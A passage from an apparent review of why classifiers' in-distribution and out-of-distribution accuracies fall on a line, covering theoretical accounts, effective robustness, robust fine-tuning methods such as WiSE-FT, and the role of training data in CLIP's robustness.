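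Ordered classifiers can still depart from the linear relation if the shift is not limited. In another of their examples, ordered classifiers with ID accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 get 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 on the new data, because one layer grows from 10% of the images to 40%. This puts the middle classifier 0.2 above the line through the other two.

Mania and Sra checked their conditions on 66 ImageNet classifiers that Recht and colleagues had tested. All dominance probabilities were below 0.09, and 76% were below 0.05. The probabilities were lower for pairs of classifiers that differed more in accuracy. The four limits on the shift come from comparing all 274,560 relevant patterns on the two test sets, and a few extreme patterns determine them. For 95% of the patterns, limits of δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 0.25 and ν₁ = ν₂ = 0.005 are enough.

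Real classifiers are therefore nearly ordered, but Proposition 1 requires exact ordering. Mania and Sra searched a grid of possible cases with dominance probabilities up to 0.05. For accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the largest deviation from a line through the outer two points was 0.084 under the wider limits and 0.045 under the tighter ones. Placing the line between the points halves these figures.

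These guarantees are much looser than the observed fit. For ordered classifiers spread over the whole ImageNet range, from 21% to 83% accuracy, the guarantee limits deviations to about 11 percentage points. The largest measured deviation was 4.4 points from a line in raw accuracy and 1 point from a line on the probit scale. The guarantee is weaker still for CIFAR-10, where covering every pattern requires δ₂ = 1.7. Shared mistakes can explain why the points don't scatter widely, but not why they fit a line so precisely.

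The argument also gives no reason to prefer the probit scale. Two straight segments in raw accuracy fit the ImageNet results almost as well as one probit line, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998. Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit may be partly a coincidence. They also leave open whether classifiers make such similar mistakes because of the training data, the types of classifier or something else.

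### Normally distributed data

Miller and colleagues derive the line from a description of the data and do not assume that classifiers share mistakes. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 form a normally distributed cloud around a point μ, and inputs labelled −1 form one around −μ. Both clouds have standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes their centres and their width:

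μ′ = α·μ + β·Δ and σ′ = γ·σ

Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers, and Δ is a random unit vector. An α below 1 brings the clouds closer together, β sets how far their centres move along Δ, and a γ above 1 makes the clouds wider.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum θ·x of the input numbers and answers with its sign. It is right when y·(θ·x) is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖·σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so:

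Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ/(‖θ‖·σ)

Putting in the shifted values μ′ and σ′ gives:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ))·cos(θ, Δ)

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − ε,

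|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ))·√(2·ln(2/ε)/d)

The slope α/γ is the factor by which the distance between the clouds (the signal) changes, divided by the factor by which their width (the noise) changes. If the clouds move 30% closer together and keep their width, the slope is 0.7. Miller and colleagues used this slope in a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and σ of about 0.03. With 95% probability, the error term is at most 0.14 on the probit scale, so a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have an OOD accuracy between about 78% and 85%. With 1,000 dimensions and the same other values, this bound would be ten times as large and practically useless.

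Nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers. The theorem has no intercept apart from the error term, so a classifier with 50% accuracy should stay near 50%. That makes sense for two equally common labels, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the fitted formula predicts about 35% accuracy on the new images for a classifier with 50% on the old ones.

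The guarantee depends on Δ being independent of the classifier. If the direction of Δ is drawn at random, a classifier trained only on the old data is independent of it, so the cosine stays small. Someone who knows θ could choose a shift that points directly against it, as in an adversarial attack. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, a shift of length 0.03 against one classifier broke the linear trend, and that classifier lost the most accuracy.

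Independence can also fail in a way that improves OOD accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution that resembled the shifted one, OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. The classifiers trained with each amount of extra data fell roughly on a separate line.

### The covariance test

In the theorem, the noise has the same strength in every direction. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and a covariance matrix describes this variation. Miller and colleagues show that the linear relation still holds if the shift multiplies the whole covariance matrix by a constant, but fails if the shift adds equally strong noise in every direction to data that vary more in some directions than in others.

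Suppose that the clouds have a variance of 1 in most directions and 0.01 in a few low-variance ones, and that the new data contain extra noise with a variance of 0.25 in every direction. The variance then grows by a factor of 1.25 in most directions but 26 in the low-variance ones. If two classifiers both have 95% ID accuracy, the accuracy of one that uses only the high-variance directions falls to about 93%, while the accuracy of one that uses only the low-variance directions falls to about 63%.

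Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 images. When they added noise of equal strength in every direction, the linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy had an R² of only 0.44. When they added noise of similar overall strength but with the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that the covariance of the noise affects the linear fit, since the images and classifiers were the same in both cases.

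Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 networks from which they had removed many of the weights. The relation was close for changes in brightness, with an average R² between 0.89 and 0.97 depending on how they removed the weights. For random pixel noise, the average R² was between 0.10 and 0.47. The linear relation generally no longer held for corruptions that affect fine detail in an image. Photographs usually vary less in fine detail than in broad areas of light and dark, so such corruptions probably change the shape of the covariance more.

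The linear relation can still hold when the covariance changes. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) studied this in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, using networks that have one hidden layer of fixed random weights and learn only how to combine that layer's outputs. The networks predict a number, and the shift changes the covariance of the inputs but not the relation between input and answer. As the amount of data, the number of input dimensions and the size of the hidden layer all grow towards infinity, OOD squared error becomes an exact linear function of ID squared error across networks of different sizes.

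The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard when it gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. They point to a similar contrast in ImageNet results, where the slope is above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for images that nearly all annotators had selected. The result requires more hidden units than training examples. With fewer, the relation is strongly curved.

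The two results are compatible because they compare different sets of classifiers. Miller and colleagues allow any θ, so two classifiers with equal ID accuracy can rely on different directions. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare networks that differ only in size, and size affects both errors through the same quantity. Whether the points form a line therefore depends on both the shift and how the classifiers differ.

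### When the line should fail

The explanations imply different conditions under which the linear relation would fail. If difficulty is the cause, the relation should fail when classifiers of equal overall skill are good at different kinds of images. If shared mistakes are the cause, it can fail when classifiers make different mistakes, or when a rare pattern of mistakes becomes common. In the Gaussian account, it fails when the covariance changes shape or when the direction of the shift is related to what the classifiers learned.

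On the tumour-detection dataset Camelyon17, classifiers with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. A single skill score cannot explain this spread, because classifiers with equal ID accuracy would have equal skill and therefore equal OOD accuracy.

Mania and Sra's conditions show more exactly where the problem lies. If two classifiers are both 95% accurate on the old patches, but one is 95% accurate and the other 50% accurate on the new patches, then the first must be right and the second wrong on at least 45% of the new patches. On the old patches this happened at most 5% of the time, because the second classifier was wrong on only 5% of them. The pattern is therefore at least nine times as common on the new patches, an increase far beyond the limits that hold for ImageNet. This increase could not be predicted from the classifiers' similarity on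 the old data, because any two classifiers with 95% accuracy have a dominance probability of at most 0.05.

In the Gaussian account, the new hospital's stains may have changed the shape of the covariance. This is plausible, but Miller and colleagues compared noise types only on CIFAR-10.

Mania and Sra's conditions are of little use for forecasting whether the linear relation will hold, because checking them requires labels for the new data and the classifiers' predictions on it, which are enough to plot the accuracies directly. The covariance of the images can be measured without labels, so in principle it could be used to predict a breakdown of the relation before labels are available. But the Gaussian theorem does not explain why the relation holds under simulated fog, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that neither their model nor those of Recht and colleagues can predict which real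 datasets will show a linear relation.

Theory from 2025 extends the Gaussian account and specifies more of the ways the line can fail. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) studies how often two classifiers give the same answer and finds that this agreement can follow a line even for linear classifiers.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features irrelevant to the true label, can be enough to break the relation. One condition is that the classifier's weights on the nuisance features point, on average, against the shift. In Theorem 1's terms, the cosine between θ and Δ is then systematically negative instead of close to zero.

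*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations. When these conditions hold, the linear relation disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues found that pooling dissimilar OOD examples can produce a linear relation, so a theory that reproduces the overall relation may still be wrong about some groups within the data.

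## Effective robustness

If in-distribution accuracy closely predicts OOD accuracy, the prediction can serve as a baseline for judging training methods. A method that raises in-distribution accuracy will also raise OOD accuracy, so a higher OOD score alone doesn't show that the method helps with the shift itself.

Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B has higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for model A. Comparing the drops isn't reliable either, because the gap between standard and shifted accuracy usually narrows as accuracy increases along the same line.

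Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with the trend. Let acc₁(f) and acc₂(f) be the ID and OOD accuracy of a model f, and let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a standard model with ID accuracy x. The model's effective robustness is:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

They find β by fitting a straight line to both accuracies of standard models only, on the logit scale, and converting its predictions back to percentages. A model on the line has a ρ of zero. On the invented probit line used earlier (slope 0.9, intercept −0.3), the predicted OOD accuracy is 67.6% for model A and 80.3% for model B. Model A's effective robustness is +7.4 points and model B's is −4.3.

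Relative robustness is the plain change in OOD accuracy when an intervention turns a model f into f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful robustness intervention needs both ρ and τ to be positive. Replacing half of a good model's answers with random guesses, as in the earlier example, gives a ρ of about +9 points, but τ is −39 because OOD accuracy falls from 88% to 49%. Moving along the invented line from 90% to 95% ID accuracy gives a τ of almost +8 points but a ρ of zero. That gain helps users of the model, but any other method that raised ID accuracy as much would have produced it.

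### The test of 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, most of them image corruptions at various strengths. The collection includes 78 standard models, 86 with an intervention meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. The interventions include adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training images, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

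Many interventions improved robustness to synthetic shifts, but the gains carried over weakly or not at all to natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions correlated more strongly with effective robustness on still frames from two video datasets, at 0.61 and 0.52.

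A fairly high correlation did not guarantee that training on a corruption would help. Effective robustness to one version of altered brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness (ρ) of −0.28 on ImageNetV2.

Some interventions helped on particular natural shifts. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of 5.4 and a τ of 6.3 on frames from YTBB-Robust, a video dataset, but a ρ of −0.2 on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, one adversarially trained network reached a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7. No intervention of this kind helped consistently across the natural shifts.

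The most consistent gains came from training on more data, though on ImageNetV2 they were small:

| Network | Extra training data | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images held by Google | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

Standard models also scatter around the line by up to about a point. GoogLeNet has a ρ of +1.0 and an ordinary ResNet-50 has −0.8, so a ρ of 1.1 for a single network is weak evidence. The Instagram result is more convincing because all four ResNeXt-101 networks pretrained on Instagram data had a ρ between 1.3 and 1.6. The gains are modest. EfficientNet-L2, for example, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the trend predicted 8.6.

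### Video frames and ImageNet-A

Taori and colleagues also measured whether networks label similar video frames consistently. The standard score is accuracy on one frame from each video. The shifted score is the share of videos for which a network correctly labels that frame and all of its similar neighbours (up to 20 frames).

Adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the other video dataset. This gain is plausible because adversarial training rewards a network for making the same prediction after a small change to its input. But it also lowers ordinary accuracy. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 62.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version.

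Taori and colleagues calculated τ by comparing only variants of ResNet-50, which share a starting model. The adversarially trained variants had an average ρ of 4.3 and an average τ of −8.5. They lost less accuracy than the trend predicted, but the ordinary ResNet-50 classified more videos correctly under the strict rule, so it would be the better choice for this task.

ImageNet-A poses a different problem because it contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on it, the rate for random guessing among 200 classes. Among stronger networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A single line fit to all the networks would make some appear robust or fragile only because of how their accuracy compares with ResNet-50's. Taori and colleagues instead fit one line to the networks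 below ResNet-50's accuracy and another to those above it, and the interventions made little difference relative to this baseline.

### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Most of these measurements come from fully trained networks, but Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) tracked ρ during training in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They took networks pretrained on a large dataset, fine-tuned them on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and measured both accuracies after every pass through the data.

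The pretrained networks moved well above the line partway through fine-tuning, then back towards it. Networks trained from random weights stayed close to the line throughout. On ImageNetV2 the effective robustness was gone by the end of training, but the same network still had some on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, the test set of household objects.

While ρ declined, ID and OOD accuracy both continued to rise, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts. Stopping at the peak of ρ would therefore preserve effective robustness but leave accuracy lower on both test sets.

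The peak was higher for larger networks, for larger and more varied pretraining data, and for fine-tuning on harder examples. At its peak, the best network also made different mistakes from standard models. Every standard model mislabeled the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, but this network got about a tenth of them right (237 images from 198 classes). Andreassen and colleagues inspected the 237 images and found no common pattern. The network's dominance probabilities were also higher than those of standard models, which violates Mania and Sra's condition for a linear relation.

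Andreassen and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of the idea that networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget their earlier training. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not preserve any more effective robustness. Keeping the original ImageNet classes as the network's possible answers didn't help either, nor did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

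### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a method that does preserve robustness. It requires a zero-shot model, which can perform a task without having been trained on examples of it. They mainly used CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web and classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class.

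The method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages each weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ contains the zero-shot weights, θ₁ contains the fine-tuned weights, and α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. The shifted score in the table is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

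| CLIP model | ImageNet | Five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned, final layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

In this experiment, ordinary fine-tuning of all layers lowered OOD accuracy itself, though not on every test set. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on ImageNetV2 but fell from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A. Averaging the weights then raised the five-set average by 8.3 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. On six other shifts, including satellite images, wildlife cameras and video frames, it raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

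Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points usually gives a useless network. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning stays in a region where the weights in between also give low error, but they leave the exact reason open. When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. In that case, the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model is more confident on most of the shifted data, so the averaged model tends to follow whichever is more accurate.

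In the same study, two learning rates produced models whose ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points but whose OOD accuracy differed by up to 8 points. A developer with only ID data could easily have picked the model that was much less accurate OOD.

### Training the final layer first

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces the loss of OOD accuracy to the final layer, or head, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. The head usually starts with random weights for a new task, so full fine-tuning adjusts the features while the head is still wrong. Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the features unchanged.

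A small example shows how full fine-tuning can fail on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies this feature by a number v. In every training example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing finds v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and the feature's weight on x₁, but the weight on x₂ receives no update because x₂ is always zero. With very small steps, training ends with v ≈ 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct only when x₂ is zero, as it is in the training data.

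Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two linear layers. If the pretrained features are perfect, linear probing has no OOD error, while fine-tuning from a randomly initialized head has some OOD error at every point in training. The theorem assumes that the OOD data vary in directions absent from the training data.

They propose training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the head would already be at v = 2, so fine-tuning would have nothing to correct. Across ten OOD test sets, average accuracy was 59.3% for fine-tuning, 66.2% for linear probing and 68.9% for the two steps in sequence. The ID averages, in the same order, were 85.1%, 82.9% and 85.7%.

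Measurements of the features partly support the explanation. On one dataset, the two-step method changed the features about a twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. However, ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of ID images only about 13% more than those of OOD images, a much smaller difference than in the linear example.

The advantage of linear probing also depends on the shift. Fine-tuning beat it on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the training data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest OOD score, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%, which reverses the order of Kumar and colleagues' averages. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, linear probing does better only when the pretrained features already suit the task, so differences in the pretrained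 features could explain the conflict.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) uses similar mathematics to explain why pretraining helps with some shifts and not others. In their linear model, the training data fully determine the weights in every direction in which those data vary. The pretrained values survive only in the remaining directions, so pretraining can help only with inputs unlike the training data. Consistent with this, none of 55 pretrained networks fine-tuned on ImageNet had a ρ above 1.8 on ImageNetV2, but some had a substantial ρ on ImageNet Sketch.

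### Follow-up work

Recent methods mostly build on weight averaging. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) combines it with a penalty during fine-tuning and reports gains in both ID and OOD accuracy across several CLIP networks. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) rescales parts of the weight change in a single fine-tuned network, without using data. The rescaling improved ID and OOD accuracy on all five shifts tested, and averaging the rescaled network with the original weights worked better than standard WiSE-FT.

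Wortsman and colleagues had tested only image classification. In object detection, *Losing the name before the box* (2026) examined whether averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights restores a detector's ability to find objects outside its fine-tuning vocabulary. It chose the mixing proportion on five test cases and applied it to a sixth, repeating this until each case had been held out once. This is a stricter test than choosing the proportion on the data used for the final score. Moving about a quarter of the way back to the pretrained weights helped in every held-out case.

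*OPDArena* (2026) found a similar benefit in language models. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, moving the weights partway back to their original values recovered OOD accuracy and could keep much of the gain on the training task. Models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers kept their OOD accuracy over a wider range of weight changes. However, the developers of a speech recognizer in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) concluded that they had not needed to move the weights back.

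### Dependence on the baseline

The value of ρ depends on which models define the trend. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fitted separate lines for three network architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that the lines coincided for some corruptions but not for others. Where the lines differ, a single baseline fitted to all three architectures would give one a positive ρ and another a negative ρ without any robustness intervention. ρ is also hard to interpret for a network partway through fine-tuning, because the network is compared with fully trained models of the same ID accuracy, which may be much weaker types of model.

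The scale used to fit the line also matters, especially at very high or low accuracy. EfficientNet-L2 scored 88.3% on ImageNet and about 80.8% on ImageNetV2. A line fitted on the logit scale gives it a ρ of 1.1. The line fitted to raw accuracy in the 2019 ImageNet replication predicts 77.8%, which would raise ρ to about 3. The two lines were fitted to different sets of models, so scale may not explain the whole difference, but the logit line is the better choice because it fits the standard models more closely.

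Where there is no clear trend, ρ has little meaning. On Camelyon17, for example, a model could be far above a fitted line and still be within the normal scatter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore calculate effective robustness only for shifts with a strong linear relation.

Even a close fit can be misleading if the models were trained on different data, because a test set that is ID for one model may be OOD for another. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi et al., 2023) found that the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrinks when the baseline accounts for several ID test sets.

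## Training data as the source of robustness

Most of the ImageNet networks that Taori and colleagues tested had little effective robustness to natural shifts. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was an exception. Its developers, Alec Radford and colleagues, reported that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, for example, CLIP loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet networks.

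CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. It learned from 400 million web images paired with free-form captions instead of class labels. Its contrastive loss trained the network to produce similar internal features for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar features for mismatched pairs. At test time it relied on written prompts such as "a photo of a dog". Any of these differences might have made it robust. Radford and colleagues had already found that the network's size and architecture did not matter.

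### Separating the possible causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined the possible causes of CLIP's robustness one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They ruled out the number of training images because earlier work had found that networks trained on random subsets of the same data stay on the usual linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

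Isolating the effect of captions required images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so the ImageNet-Captions dataset pairs 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images with the titles, descriptions and tags from their original Flickr entries. This text includes the name of the correct class for 94% of the images in the dataset.

They then trained a small version of CLIP on the images and captions, and the same image network on the same images with class labels. On most natural shifts, the two kinds of network followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. On those shifts, captions therefore added little or no robustness when the images stayed the same.

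However, even the best set of captions gave only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the caption-trained networks may have had too little text to learn from. To address this, Fang and colleagues started from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained CLIP, which had already learned from all 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

A second experiment kept the varied images but removed most of the language. It used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photos on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone using SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as ordinary labels. Only 11.4% of the images had exactly one match. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet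 and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

The remaining candidates had little effect:

- **Prompts:** Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of wording, including random words around the class name. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect.
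- **Contrastive loss:** several image-only methods with losses of this kind, trained on ImageNet, had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and they attribute its effect to greater diversity. The evidence for the diversity explanation is weaker, because they did not measure diversity or vary it separately, and YFCC differs from ImageNet in many other ways, including how people selected the images.

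### Choosing the in-distribution test set

ImageNet is not in-distribution for a network trained on YFCC, and Shi and colleagues found that which networks appear more robust can depend on whose in-distribution test set is used as the baseline. At a given ImageNet accuracy, networks trained on YFCC mostly had higher ImageNetV2 accuracy than those trained on ImageNet. When they compared networks at the same accuracy on a YFCC test set instead, the ones trained on ImageNet mostly had higher ImageNetV2 accuracy.

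Which of two networks looks more robust can depend on the test set used as the baseline. In an invented example, two networks both score 38% on ImageNetV2. The one trained on ImageNet scores 50% on ImageNet and 25% on YFCC, while the one trained on YFCC scores 43% on ImageNet and 35% on YFCC. With ImageNet as the baseline, the YFCC network looks more robust because it matches the other network on ImageNetV2 despite a lower baseline score. With YFCC as the baseline, the ImageNet network looks more robust for the same reason. In both cases, the network that looks more robust is the one whose baseline score understates how well it does on its own kind of data.

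Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID scores at once, one for each training distribution:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁·logit(acc₁) + w₂·logit(acc₂) + b

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the two ID test sets, and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted constants. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the vertical distance from it. To fit the plane, they trained networks on each dataset, on subsets of each, and on mixtures of the two. YFCC has no class labels, so they built its test set by matching captions to class names. They did the same for LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

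The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues fitted both baselines to all the networks in each comparison, so the ImageNet networks have negative values in the first column instead of zero.

| Comparison | Trained on | ImageNet score only | Both ID scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
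| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The plane also predicted accuracy much better. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 with one ID score to 0.982 with two.

Part of this improvement may be an artifact of the fit. A network's accuracy on LAION partly indicates whether it was trained on LAION, so a plane that includes this score can account for a difference between the two groups. A better test uses networks left out of the fit. For publicly available CLIP networks trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R alone it fell from 39.8 to 7.5, so some of the advantage remained there.

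None of this changes the OOD accuracies. At equal ImageNet accuracy, a LAION network still recognizes more sketches than an ImageNet network and is the better choice for classifying them. Shi and colleagues found that the LAION network's OOD accuracy is mostly what one would expect from its scores on both kinds of ID data. This fits with Fang and colleagues' finding that the data matter most, but it casts doubt on the idea that CLIP is inherently more robust to distribution shift.

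The method requires knowing what each network learned from. It therefore can't settle the matter for OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training images are private.

### Removing close matches to the test images

A more basic doubt about CLIP's scores is whether the test sets are OOD for CLIP. ImageNet-Sketch is OOD for a network trained almost entirely on photographs, but CLIP's training images come from the web, which contains many sketches, including some of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set.

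They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their features in an existing CLIP network, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction. CLIP's accuracy rose with a test image's similarity to its closest match in the training data. It was about 35% for sketches whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% for sketches with duplicates.

This correlation does not prove that the close matches caused the high scores, since common objects drawn in a common way may be easier to classify. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the matches and retrained. For every test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. The remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. This filter is much stricter than removing duplicates, and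 for ImageNet-Sketch it deleted 8.3 million of about 200 million images.

Retraining CLIP without the images that closely matched ImageNet-Sketch lowered its accuracy on that test set only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained network scored 68.3% on ImageNet, and a standard ImageNet network with that score would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. A similar filter for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close matches contributed to CLIP's performance, but CLIP kept most of its advantage over standard ImageNet networks without them.

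The filter left many other sketches, though. If a test image was a drawing of a dog, the filter removed similar drawings of dogs but could leave drawings of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that CLIP might combine what it learned from these with what it learned from photographs of dogs. They did not try to delete every sketch because they saw no clear way to define the category. For instance, it was unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count.

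### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues attempted this separation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They sorted images into natural ones, which keep fine texture, and renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. They put images with elements of both, or of neither, into an ambiguous class. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers to sort the rest.

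They set the classifiers so that about 98% of the images assigned to a class in a validation sample belonged there. By this standard, at least 7.9% of the roughly 200 million LAION images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The dataset from the 2023 study, from which the researchers had removed close matches to six test sets, still contained at least 6.4% renditions.

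Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and compared it with CLIP trained on 57 million random LAION images. For two more training sets, they replaced some of the natural images with renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained pictures in the wrong style. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned sets.

| Training images (57 million in total) | Natural test images | Renditions |
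|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most of the rendition test sets, the network trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the network whose training data included renditions. It was slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio on renditions hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so there was no sign that more natural images would close the gap.

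The cautious sorting also removed ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures consisting mostly of text, which might have contributed to the drop in accuracy. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because adding clear renditions in the replacement experiments was enough to restore the accuracy. A few percent of the images sorted as "natural" were probably something else, so the true accuracy without any renditions may be even lower than 17.8%.

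Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP's success on renditions comes largely from having seen renditions, and that domain generalization remains unsolved even with very large datasets. The evidence is strong for changes of style but less clear for other shifts. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mainly of photographs, the network trained on natural images had as much effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION. Perhaps web photographs already include the unusual viewpoints and backgrounds in those test sets, so that this robustness would also come from having seen similar images. None of the studies in this series tested this by removing such photographs.

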